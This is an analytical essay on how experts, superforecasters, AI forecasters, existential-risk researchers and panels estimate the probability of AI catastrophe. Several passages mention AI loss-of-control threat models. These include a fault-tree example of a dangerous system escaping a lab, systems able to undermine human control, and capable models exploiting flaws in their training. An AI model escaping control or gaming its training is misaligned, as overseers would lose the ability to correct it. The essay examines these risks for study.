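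The superforecasters also expect faster progress in software than the experts do. They predict that by 2028 AI will complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the experts expect this by 2030 and the public by 2037. All three dates may be too late. When the survey began in April 2026, the best AI could do tasks of about an hour and a half at that reliability, and the experts and superforecasters expected about three and a half hours by the end of the year. METR measured more than three hours for a new model before the survey closed.

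The next wave, in May and June 2026, asked about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines this as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, with AI as the direct cause. A permanent loss of human control without mass death would not count. The median expert's probabilities depended heavily on how capable AI becomes by 2030:

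| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These experts also expect great benefits from rapid progress. In the next wave, they predicted that rapid progress would raise US life expectancy to 95 by 2100, compared with 85 if progress is slow (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*).

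Superforecasters were more sceptical than experts about extinction, but not about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage, while the experts gave 62% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Many of them may still be alive in 2050, which would make this question a better test of the two groups than extinction by 2100.

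### Forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems

One of LEAP's questions has already been tested. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, and people had solved only one of them. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The professions and the superforecasters largely agreed.

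A quarter of the individual experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Those with high estimates often cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind, an AI company, that the company was close to solving one of the problems. Those with low estimates tended to think that current AI could apply known techniques but could not make deep conceptual breakthroughs. One specialist in mathematics wrote that such AI did not seem able to do this sort of creative work at all.

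On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Up to 10,000 AI agents had found it in about 88 hours. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that his team had set the agents on all six open Millennium Prize problems without expecting them to solve any. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been working on closely related problems for almost a year. They too had used AI extensively (Willison, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026), so the dispute over credit hardly affects the forecast.

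On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. The same day, Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof has 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

AI had therefore helped to solve two of the problems within about 15 months of the survey. The experts who doubted that current AI could do this were wrong, as were people outside the panel. In June 2026, the 17 forecasters who had answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035 for a solution by AI working independently, although the solution also had to be published in a peer-reviewed journal.

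LEAP's question may still resolve in favour of the doubters, because it depends on the Clay Institute's rules. The institute recognises a solution only if it has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians generally accept it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says that these rules made a 2027 date almost impossible, and gives it a 2% chance. He gave a 40% chance for 2030, about twice the median of either group.

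If the institute accepts a solution by 2030, Mayland's forecast for that date will score 0.36 and the median expert's 0.64. If it takes about seven years, as it did for the one earlier solution, the answer for 2030 will be no, and the people who were wrong about AI will score better.

The question was a small example of a composite one, since it depended on how hard the problems are, how fast AI improves and how a mathematical institute awards prizes. The mathematician quoted in the survey knew most about the difficulty of the problems but drew the wrong conclusion, because the answer also depended on the speed of AI progress. Mayland says his own forecast depended most on how seriously he took DeepMind's chief executive. He describes this part of forecasting as filtering out nonsense, since nobody can know everything. His judgment was good here, although a different company solved the problem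 first.

### Whether to defer to superforecasters

Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the AI scenario *AI 2027*, thinks that superforecasters' views on AI risk should hardly change anyone's mind. He gives four main reasons for deferring to someone, and argues that none applies:

- They have a good record in exactly the relevant domain. Superforecasters' record is in geopolitics, and they have repeatedly underestimated AI.
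- They belong to a profession that selects strongly for being right. Mathematicians do, because other people can check their proofs. Larsen thinks that the selection of superforecasters is much weaker.
- They make correct arguments. The superforecasters he has met seemed reasonable but knew little about AI, and relied on points such as how rarely new technology has threatened extinction.
- They are honest and much cleverer than the person deferring. He doesn't think that this is true of superforecasters in general.

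The third reason depends on a few conversations. The superforecasters in the 2023 adversarial collaboration could summarise the other side's case well, so at least some sceptics understand the arguments and reject them.

Other critics add that the value of expertise varies with the question. They argue that specialised knowledge is decisive in chess, where nobody would ask a superforecaster for the best move, but matters less in geopolitics, and that the long-term future of AI falls somewhere between the two.

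A defender of superforecasters replied to Larsen that his first reason would count against everyone, because AI risk depends on regulation, on how quickly businesses adopt AI and on what the technology can do, and no one has a verified record in all of these. An AI specialist who is called an expert on the whole question may just have strong opinions about a complicated subject. The defender also warned that people who find no clear expert often conclude that they should trust themselves, even though they have no record on the question either.

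The two also disagreed about the relevance of history. Larsen thinks the safety record of past inventions is the wrong comparison because AI resembles a new intelligent species more than an ordinary technology. The defender found it partly circular to dismiss superforecasters for disagreeing with this view. Larsen accepts that he is judging them by his own views, but thinks it reasonable to defer less to people whose arguments seem wrong.

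The defender conceded that superforecasters' poor record on AI tests should reduce trust in them, and asked someone to work out by how much. The likelihood ratio gives a rough answer. On each of the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, the specialists assigned the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the specialists understood AI progress better. But all four results depend on how fast AI improves in general. If they count as only one independent result, the ratio is about 3.

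Even the larger ratio concerns only the pace of progress. Correcting a forecast of the pace changes the total, but perhaps not by enough to explain the disagreement about catastrophe. Take the LEAP experts' figures for 2100, and suppose that progress must be either slow or rapid. Someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance gets a total of:

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%

Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50% roughly doubles the estimate, to 6%. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists' median probability of an AI catastrophe was almost six times the superforecasters'. By 2023, superforecasters were also more confident than Carlsmith that the technology would arrive, but they still gave a much lower total probability.

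Larsen's case is therefore persuasive on how quickly AI will improve, where AI specialists have the better record. It is weaker on whether governments will react in time to a warning, a question closer to the geopolitical ones that superforecasters answer well. Neither group has a record on whether AI systems that have already done great damage could take control permanently.

### AI systems as forecasters

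AI systems are a new kind of generalist forecaster. They can answer questions on any subject in minutes, and researchers can test them on far more questions than any person would answer. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested leading models on 464 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The models beat the site's crowd but did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters.

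Newer results show a smaller gap between AI models and superforecasters. On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, the best model had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101 in October 2025, while superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better). If the trend continued, models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Extending Metaculus's own trend gave about June 2027 for basic models. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of Metaculus's analyses up to May 2026, reports that the site's team of professional forecasters had beaten a team of AI systems in every comparison, although one of the four quarterly results was not statistically significant.

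Companies improve on the basic models by adding programs that search for evidence, split up the research and combine several answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimates that by July 2026 the best such systems would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale, against 36 for top professionals. One of them, from the company Preseen, came third in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, behind two people. Midway through the summer tournament it had fallen to about 40th, which shows how much luck is involved in a tournament of about fifty questions.

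Claims that AI already equals superforecasters mostly come from tests on past events. These tests are fast, but a model's training data may include the outcome, or the model may find it in a search, and telling the model to ignore this information does not work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* therefore relies only on tests on events that have not happened yet.

In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment also objects to some of those tests. It points out that superforecasters answered ForecastBench's questions only once, in 2024, and that AI systems now answer different ones. Adjusting for the difference in difficulty between the two sets adds uncertainty. Many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where access to data matters more than judgment. Developers also get many attempts. If a slightly inferior system has a 2% chance of beating the superforecasters'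 score by luck, the chance that at least one of fifty such systems beats it is 64%.

These problems are real, though Good Judgment has a reason to stress them because it sells human forecasts. Its claim that superforecasters are almost 50% more accurate on questions from prediction markets is harder to assess. It reports a score of 0.40 for superforecasters and 0.59 for the best AI system. On the usual scale, both would be worse than always answering 50%, so the figures may be misprints. Early in 2026, the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel predicted that AI would overtake superforecasters on ForecastBench by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert predicted.

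The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that geopolitical events are so unpredictable that skilled people already forecast them about as accurately as possible, and that AI will not do meaningfully better. If they are right, better forecasters, whether human or AI, will not reduce the uncertainty about how governments would respond to dangerous AI.

AI systems could still help with a composite question by running checks that would take human forecasters weeks. A researcher could ask one system for hundreds of conditional probabilities, change the order of the premises and check whether the totals agree. However, consistent answers can all be wrong, and an AI system's record of forecasting elections and wars a few months ahead is no better evidence about its forecasts of AI catastrophe than a similar record would be for a person.

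The author of the blog Astral Codex Ten asked two forecasting systems a question relevant to the risk of AI catastrophe, which was whether the United States and China will agree to slow down AI, with technical checks on each other's data centres. FutureSearch's system gave a probability of 1%, and Preseen's gave 2.2%. He supports such a treaty and remained hopeful, reasoning that the question was unlike those on which the systems had performed well. He admits that this was the first time they had seriously challenged his views.

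## The claim of existential risk studies to the whole question

Forecasters treat AI catastrophe as one question among hundreds, while existential risk studies is an academic field devoted to such outcomes. These include human extinction, the permanent collapse of civilisation and, on most definitions, anything else that would ruin humanity's future for good. If any discipline has authority over the whole question, it should be this one.

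### How the field formed

People wrote about the end of humanity long before existential risk studies became a field. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) begins with writers such as Mary Shelley, whose novel *The Last Man* (1826) describes a plague that leaves one survivor. After 1945, physicists who had built the atomic bomb warned the public about nuclear war, and biologists later warned about pesticides and overpopulation. They usually considered one danger at a time. Beard and Torres date the unified field to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who treated all such dangers together. He defined an existential risk as one that could destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

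Beard and Torres divide the field's history up to 2020 into three overlapping waves:

- Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to overcome their biological limits, shaped the first wave. They feared extinction largely because it would prevent an enormous and happy future.
- Effective altruists brought money and many new researchers after 2009. Most were longtermists, who give great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future, and they liked to put probabilities on their beliefs.
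- Researchers from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy have more recently studied how connected systems fail. They share no single ethical theory.

Beard and Torres belong to the third group, which may bias their account of the other two. But they think longtermists still offer valuable insights.

Bostrom founded the field's best-known centre, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in 2005. Others followed, including the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011 and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. The Oxford institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to its closing statement, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and later decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Oxford thanked the researchers for an important contribution, in a statement quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has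 shut down (2005–2024)*. The institute's final report suggests that it should have put more effort into university politics, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate but his institute couldn't survive*. The closure is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the research, but it shows that even a famous centre was insecure.

### What specialists can miss

The field's strongest claim is that it alone studies the whole outcome, and so notices interactions that each discipline leaves out. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) gives the example of governments cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. This could be fairly safe while the spraying continued, but if a nuclear war or a solar storm stopped it for years, the warming that the particles had been offsetting would arrive quickly. Both a climate scientist who assumes peace and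 a military analyst who assumes today's climate would miss this danger.

AI may interact with other dangers in a similar way. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) describes work arguing that current AI systems could weaken cybersecurity and increase tension between states, which would make nuclear war more likely. Someone who studies only whether AI systems pursue harmful goals would leave out this risk.

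Researchers in the field also ask about outcomes that specialists prefer not to consider. When David Manheim asked experts in infectious disease how likely a natural disease was to kill a billion people, they disputed whether this could happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why it couldn't, then had them imagine what such a disease would be like. All but one stopped calling it impossible, and that one said public health measures would always be enough. That answer is more useful than a flat denial because other people can examine the assumption behind it.

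Researchers outside existential risk studies also look across domains. Those who study systemic risk examine how failures spread between systems, and RAND has assessed global catastrophic risks for the US government. Existential risk researchers used to mostly trace one cause at a time, from a particular danger to extinction, and interactions between causes became a major subject only in the field's third wave.

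### How researchers put numbers on the risk

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed how researchers had estimated the probability of existential catastrophes and rated ten methods on four criteria. The table shows six of the methods and three of the criteria. Rigour here means making good use of limited evidence.

| Method | How it works | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use |
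|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model | Extends a pattern in past events, or multiplies the chances of a few steps | Low | Low | High |
| Fault tree | Works back from a failure to the combinations of events that could cause it | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian network | Also represents how the events depend on one another | High to medium | High | Low |
| Individual judgment | One person considers the evidence and gives a number | Low to medium | Very low | High |
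| Survey | Combines many people's separate answers | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Structured elicitation | Experts exchange reasons before giving final answers | High to medium | Medium | Low |

A fault tree joins events with "and" and "or". Suppose a dangerous AI system gets out of a laboratory if someone steals it or deliberately releases it, and safeguards then fail. If theft has a 10% chance, release 20% and safeguard failure 50%, and all three are independent, the chance of theft or release is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%. The chance that the system gets out is half that, or 14%. The tree also shows that better safeguards would reduce the risk from both theft and release, while better locks would reduce only the risk from theft.

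Toy models are simpler but can give almost any answer. Two analyses used the same model to estimate the risk that experiments on influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape control, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

One method in the review, the doomsday argument, uses no evidence about particular dangers, so it can't tell us how much AI adds to the risk. It assumes that we are a random sample of everyone who will ever live, which gives a 95% chance that we are not among the first 5% of humans. If about 100 billion people have been born so far, this implies a 95% chance that the total will be below 2 trillion. Beard and colleagues rate such arguments very low on everything except ease of use, though they think the arguments can suggest a starting point.

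About 45% of the sources in the review relied at least partly on somebody's subjective judgment, including every source on AI. The best-rated method overall was to adapt a large existing model, as researchers have done with climate models, but nobody has a comparable model of AI catastrophe. Beard and colleagues therefore recommended structured elicitation for AI, such as the Delphi method or a newer procedure in which experts argue openly and then submit anonymous estimates. The 2022 forecasting tournament later did something similar.

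These ratings are the reviewers' informal judgments and don't show which methods give accurate answers. In *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, Baum (2020) replied that better analysis will need large investments and that researchers should design it to support decisions. He also pointed out that the probability depends on how severe a catastrophe has to be to count. According to an online post about the exchange, also titled *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, Beard and colleagues accepted that more rigorous methods tend to be harder to use, but thought the field could easily improve both rigor and ease of use.

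### Whether the field has the authority of a discipline

To have authority, a discipline needs its members to understand its questions in the same way, and in existential risk studies they only partly do. Some researchers follow Bostrom's definition, some define an existential catastrophe as the loss of much of the future's expected value, and others prefer to talk about extinction or collapse. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century. Journalists often report this as the chance of extinction, but Ord's estimate also covers other outcomes.

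Training in the field is also limited. Beard and colleagues report that most people can learn within a few hours to state their uncertainty reliably, but that few of those who published their own estimates of existential risk mentioned having had such training. The field has conferences, mainly in Britain and the United States, but no journal that covers its full range. Researchers usually bring their methods from other fields. People trained in philosophy, ecology, law, genetics, conservation biology and cosmology wrote one influential Cambridge paper. This mix of backgrounds helps researchers see connections, but it gives outsiders no common qualification to look for.

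Criticism is one of the field's strengths. Beard and colleagues complain that other researchers keep repeating weak or discredited estimates when better ones are available, and Beard and Torres see little scientific value in the cosmologist Martin Rees's 2003 estimate that civilisation had perhaps a 50% chance of surviving the next hundred years. But many of the sharpest critics work in the field, and Beard and Torres suspect that some people have kept quiet for fear of harming its funding. Open Philanthropy has given large sums for work on existential risk. It also funded Jehn and colleagues' study, which criticises the field's narrow membership, so its money has not prevented all criticism.

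Existential risk researchers have no track record showing that they estimate the probability of existential catastrophe well. People can detect when their methods fail on asteroid risk, because impacts leave craters and astronomers can count near misses. For AI catastrophe, they, like superforecasters, can build a track record only on other questions.

### Values, membership and evidence

Cremer and Kemp make the most serious criticism of the field's estimates. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the field. This approach combines transhumanism, the utilitarian aim of creating as much well-being as possible, and a strong form of longtermism. Under Bostrom's later definition, a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, though many people would consider it a good future.

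What counts as an existential catastrophe can change its probability as well as its importance. Suppose a permanent ban on advanced AI would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 2%, but would create a separate 20% chance of ending major technological progress. The ban lowers existential risk to 2% if only extinction counts but raises it to 22% if stagnation counts too, so two people could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether the ban reduces the risk.

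Cremer and Kemp also object that the field often treats dangerous technology as unstoppable. They point to a 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have discouraged further research. Anyone who wrongly assumes that governments can't stop AI will overestimate the chance of catastrophe. The researchers who make such assumptions mostly work at a few elite universities or near San Francisco, with money from very rich donors. Cremer and Kemp want a wider range of people in the field and citizens' assemblies to examine its recommendations.

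Cremer and Kemp argue that it matters whether existential risk scholars represent humanity, because these scholars do more than explore ideas. They seek influence and have it, including in a report by the UN Secretary-General. A reasonable reply is that nearly everyone thinks extinction would be terrible, so researchers can estimate its probability without settling what the best future would be. Cremer and Kemp largely agree, and recommend separating the study of extinction risk from the ethics of the future. For AI, this would separate Carlsmith's first five premises from his sixth, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

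Their case for democracy is stronger for deciding which risks to accept than for estimating them. They cite a mathematical result that a diverse group can solve problems better than a group of more able but similar people. But in that model, members can recognise a better solution when someone finds one, and people can't recognise a better estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe in the same way. A wider membership could still help by making it less likely that everyone makes the same mistake.

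The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned the evidence that preventing existential catastrophe is as valuable as longtermists believe. Jehn and colleagues report his conclusion that the cost-effectiveness of prevention depends strongly on the assumptions, although prevention is probably worthwhile because the world spends so little on it. One important assumption is the level of risk in later centuries. Suppose every century that humanity survives is equally valuable and each has a 20% risk of extinction. Humanity can then expect to survive about four more centuries, and removing this century's risk adds one. If the risk falls to 0.1% in every later century, removing this century's risk adds 200. Showing that prevention has enormous value therefore requires evidence about risks hundreds of years from now, as well as evidence that the risk today is high. Evidence about those distant risks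 is even harder to get than evidence about AI in this century.

### A larger field with similar members

Jehn and colleagues counted publications that use the terms "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". Annual output grew from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. The subjects also became more varied, with a substantial group of papers on feeding people after a global disaster. About a quarter of each year's publications concern AI, while too few concern nuclear war to form a separate group. The count misses much technical work on AI safety, which researchers often publish on online forums.

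The field's authors have not diversified as much as its subjects. Judging by first names, about 75% of the authors are men, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman. Authors in the United States and Britain contribute about 60% of the publications. Kemp co-wrote both this study and the earlier critique, but anyone can check the counts using the public data and code.

The field has gained more contact with governments and international bodies. The UN's Pact for the Future mentioned existential risks in 2024. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review of the field from Cambridge, thanks staff at the UN's disaster-risk office and the International Science Council for their help. These are signs that outsiders take the field's questions seriously, but not that they accept its probabilities.

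### Owning the question

A field can set the terms of a question and gather the evidence without having authority over the answer. A national statistics office, for example, defines unemployment and collects the figures, but it isn't necessarily the best forecaster of next year's rate.

Existential risk researchers have a good claim to the whole question of AI catastrophe, or at least to a share of it. They asked it when few other academics would, and they are used to looking for dangers that fall between disciplines. Their claim would be stronger if they defined outcomes in terms that people with different values could accept, such as the number of deaths. Jehn and colleagues suggest regular assessments like those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel's authors state how likely something is and, separately, how confident they are in that judgment. An AI assessment could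 put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, with very low confidence in that figure.

To claim authority on the whole question, existential risk researchers would need evidence that they estimate the total risk better than other informed people do. The 2022 forecasting tournament doesn't provide it, because nobody can yet score its forecasts of extinction. Until such evidence exists, a government could reasonably ask these researchers which dangers and interactions an estimate has left out, without giving their own estimates more weight than anyone else's.

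## Whether a group can hold expertise that no member has

A panel that publishes a single answer has to agree on it, unlike the members of an academic field. Such a panel might be an expert on AI catastrophe even if none of its members is.

### A paper that no author could vouch for

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig describes a physics experiment on charmed particles. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five teams then searched more than two million photographs and found 47 charm events. The resulting paper has 99 authors, many of whom did not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result had required it.

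Hardwig reduces such work to a chain of five people. For example, suppose Asha has counted the events in the photographs, and Boris has measured the beam. Clara takes Asha's word for the count and knows how to correct it for events that the cameras missed. David takes Boris's and Clara's word for their numbers and knows how to turn them into a result, which Eve accepts on his word.

Hardwig offers two answers to the question of who knows the result. One is that David and Eve know it "vicariously", by trusting people who have evidence they themselves lack and may not understand. The other is that only the group knows it, so each member may say "we know" but not "I know". Hardwig suggests that the second may be easier to accept, because it keeps the old idea that a knower must have the evidence. A third option is to deny that anyone knows the result, but then much of modern science would not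 be knowledge.

Whichever answer is right, the physicists have an advantage over a panel on AI catastrophe. Every step in their chain has someone competent to do it, including the steps that connect one person's work to another's, even though no one has all the evidence. Clara knows the correction and David knows the formula. A panel on AI also has a formula, the chain rule, but may have no member who can estimate some of the numbers it requires, such as the probability that governments would respond in a particular way if AI systems were already seeking power. Dividing the work among more people doesn't help if none of them can estimate those numbers.

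### Whether a group can know what no member knows

The philosopher Alexander Bird goes further than Hardwig. He thinks a scientific community can know something that none of its members knows, if the community is well enough integrated. *Are philosophers functionally integrated enough to socially know?* identifies the community of semiconductor physicists as his main example, and suggests that some communities of philosophers aren't yet integrated enough. Bird bases his account on the function of knowledge. People reason and act on what they know, and a community can use its published results in the same way.

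*Functioning but aimless science* explains that Bird also takes scientific knowledge to depend on more than what is in people's minds. Suppose a scientist publishes a discovery, everyone forgets it, and a fire destroys the last copy of the paper. On Bird's view, the fire reduces scientific knowledge even though it changes nothing in anyone's mind.

*Defending the Socially Extended Notion of Scientific Knowledge* sets out and tries to answer two objections to Bird's account from another philosopher, Jennifer Lackey. The first is that a group can reasonably act on what it knows, but groups act only through their members, and no member can act on a discovery that everyone has forgotten. Lackey would say that the community is only in a position to know it. The second is that new evidence can undermine knowledge. For example, people who learn that a thermometer is broken no longer know the temperature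 from reading it. If knowledge can sit in a library without being in anyone's mind, it is unclear how such evidence could undermine it. The article replies that Bird's account is compatible with plausible principles about action, and that new evidence can undermine a community's knowledge, though it rarely does.

*Nonreductive group knowledge revisited* takes a position between the two. It argues that some group knowledge is more than the sum of what the members know, but still depends on facts about the members.

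Lackey's standard is more useful for estimating AI risk. Suppose one company's engineers have shown that a safeguard fails, and their report is public, but nobody on the panel has read it. The scientific community may know about the failure in Bird's sense, but the panel's estimate will still be too low. A group's expertise therefore depends on whether one member's knowledge reaches the members who need it.

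### Three experts and an inconsistent committee

Even if every member's knowledge reaches the others, the group still has to turn their views into one answer, and voting can fail to do this. In *Group knowledge and group rationality*, the political theorist Christian List imagines three experts on air pollution who vote on whether particle pollution in a city exceeds a certain level, whether pollution above that level would significantly increase residents' risk of respiratory disease, and whether residents have such an increased risk.

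| | Pollution exceeds the level | If it does, the risk is higher | The risk is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, a committee accepts two premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them, even though each member's views are consistent. A panel on AI could do this by agreeing that AI systems will become able to take control and that systems with this ability would use it, while voting that no takeover will happen.

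Majority voting is not the only procedure with this problem. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved that no procedure can always produce complete and consistent answers to connected questions like these if it accepts any consistent views the members hold, gives all members equal weight, and treats every question in the same way.

A group therefore has to give something up. It can let one person decide, or answer only the questions everyone agrees on. It can vote on the conclusion alone, which hides its reasons. Or it can vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion, but then the three experts would announce that the risk is higher even though two of them think it isn't. Voting on premises also gives power to whoever chooses them. If the committee votes on the first and third columns instead, it has to conclude that pollution above the level would not increase the risk.

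### When specialists should each decide one premise

In List's distributed premise-based procedure, the group divides into teams of specialists, each team votes on one premise, and the group deduces the conclusion from the results. This gives up equal weight for members as well as equal treatment of the questions.

Suppose that a conclusion is true only if three premises are all true, and that nine people can each judge any one premise correctly 70% of the time. If the conclusion is true, each of them will accept all three premises, and so the conclusion, only 0.7³ or 34% of the time. A majority vote on the conclusion will therefore usually reject it, and adding more people of the same ability makes this worse. The alternative is to have three specialists judge each premise. Here is how the methods compare if specialists are right 85% of the time and everyone's errors are independent:

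| Method | Accepts the conclusion when it is true | Accepts it when exactly one premise is false |
|---|---|---|
| All nine vote on the conclusion | 16% | 0.5% |
| All nine vote on each premise | 73% | 8% |
| Three specialists vote on each premise | 83% | 5% |

Voting on the conclusion is good only at avoiding false alarms. If the conclusion is that AI will cause a catastrophe, missing a real danger is probably the worse mistake, which favours voting on the premises. A large group voting on a conclusion with *k* premises will reliably recognise when it is true only if each member's chance of being right about each premise is above the *k*th root of one half, which is 71% for two premises, 79% for three and 89% for six.

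When people specialise, fewer of them vote on each premise, so each has to be more accurate. In this example, specialists have to be right about 81% of the time to beat nine generalists who are right 70% of the time. The necessary improvement is often smaller. List calculates that with 50 people, two premises and generalists who are right 60% of the time, specialists need to be right only about 64% of the time.

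### What the procedure leaves unsolved

Yes-or-no votes discard uncertainty. If a panel thinks each of six premises has a 70% chance of being true, given the earlier ones, it will accept all six and predict a catastrophe, even though its own estimates imply only a 12% chance of one. Conversely, Carlsmith gave two of his premises a 40% chance each in 2021 and put the overall chance of catastrophe at 5%. A panel that shared his views would have voted against both premises and concluded that there would be no catastrophe.

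*Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2017) extends the premise-based approach to probabilities. The teams then don't have to round every judgment to yes or no, but they still need conditional probabilities that span their fields when premises depend on one another. The teams' errors may also be correlated, in which case nine votes may provide little more evidence than one.

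The calculation also assumes that specialists are right more than half the time. If they are right less often than that, a larger team is more likely to be wrong than a smaller one. Specialists have no track record on whether AI systems could keep control permanently, so nobody knows whether the assumption holds. Under List's assumptions, the ideal weight for each member's vote is proportional to the logarithm of *r* / (1 − *r*), where *r* is how often that member is right. A member who is right 90% of the time should therefore have more than five times the vote of one who is right 60% of the time. Without track records, a panel on AI catastrophe can't calculate these weights.

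### The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has been combining specialists' findings since 1988. Three working groups of scientists write its assessments, covering the physical climate, the effects of warming and ways to limit it. Other experts and governments comment on the drafts, and a synthesis report connects the three groups' findings.

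The authors handle disagreement partly by using terms with fixed meanings. They rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how consistent it is. Where they can, they also give a likelihood. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. For example, the 2021 assessment says that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air is likely to cause 2.5–4 °C of warming in the long run, a range that scientists can all accept even if they disagree about the exact figure.

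The panel gives no overall probability of a climate catastrophe. Its projections are conditional on scenarios for future emissions, and it doesn't say how likely each scenario is. It therefore doesn't combine its physical projections with a forecast of what governments will do. Combining technical and political forecasts is also one of the hardest parts of estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe.

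### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), comes from a mandate that governments agreed at a 2023 summit on AI safety. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 30 people wrote it, and over 100 experts contributed, including a panel of advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Outside specialists checked early drafts, then the advisers, companies and civil society groups commented on a combined version. The writers decided which comments to accept.

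Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report, but according to a disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent his views or those of anyone else involved. The report is therefore in much the same position as Hardwig's physics paper, since a group vouches for it but perhaps no member believes every sentence.

The procedures for the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* require it to acknowledge where and why experts disagree. Its section on loss of control does this well. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that people will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to three factors, all of which such a catastrophe would require: AI systems that can undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and deployment where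 they have the opportunity to do so.

These three factors are close to a chain of premises, and the report describes some of the connections between them. Early evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to exploit mistakes in their training, so the first factor makes the second more likely. Competition may push companies to deploy systems with weaker safeguards, which affects the third. But the report gives no probability for any of the factors or for all three together, and calls the likelihood of losing control uncertain. A separate team could have estimated the probability of each factor, but somebody would also have had to estimate how much each one changes the next.

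Careful review also takes time. The report, which uses evidence from before December 2025, says that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Within months of its publication, METR's measurements put that figure at more than three hours.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The United Nations has a separate group, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly approved its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

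The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by the panel's 40 members, warns that the gap between AI's abilities and people's means of managing its risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes, but does not estimate how likely they are. Its list of evidence gaps includes how much AI helps people who want to start a pandemic. The panel's mandate also excludes military AI, so even a probability that all the members accepted would leave out one route to catastrophe.

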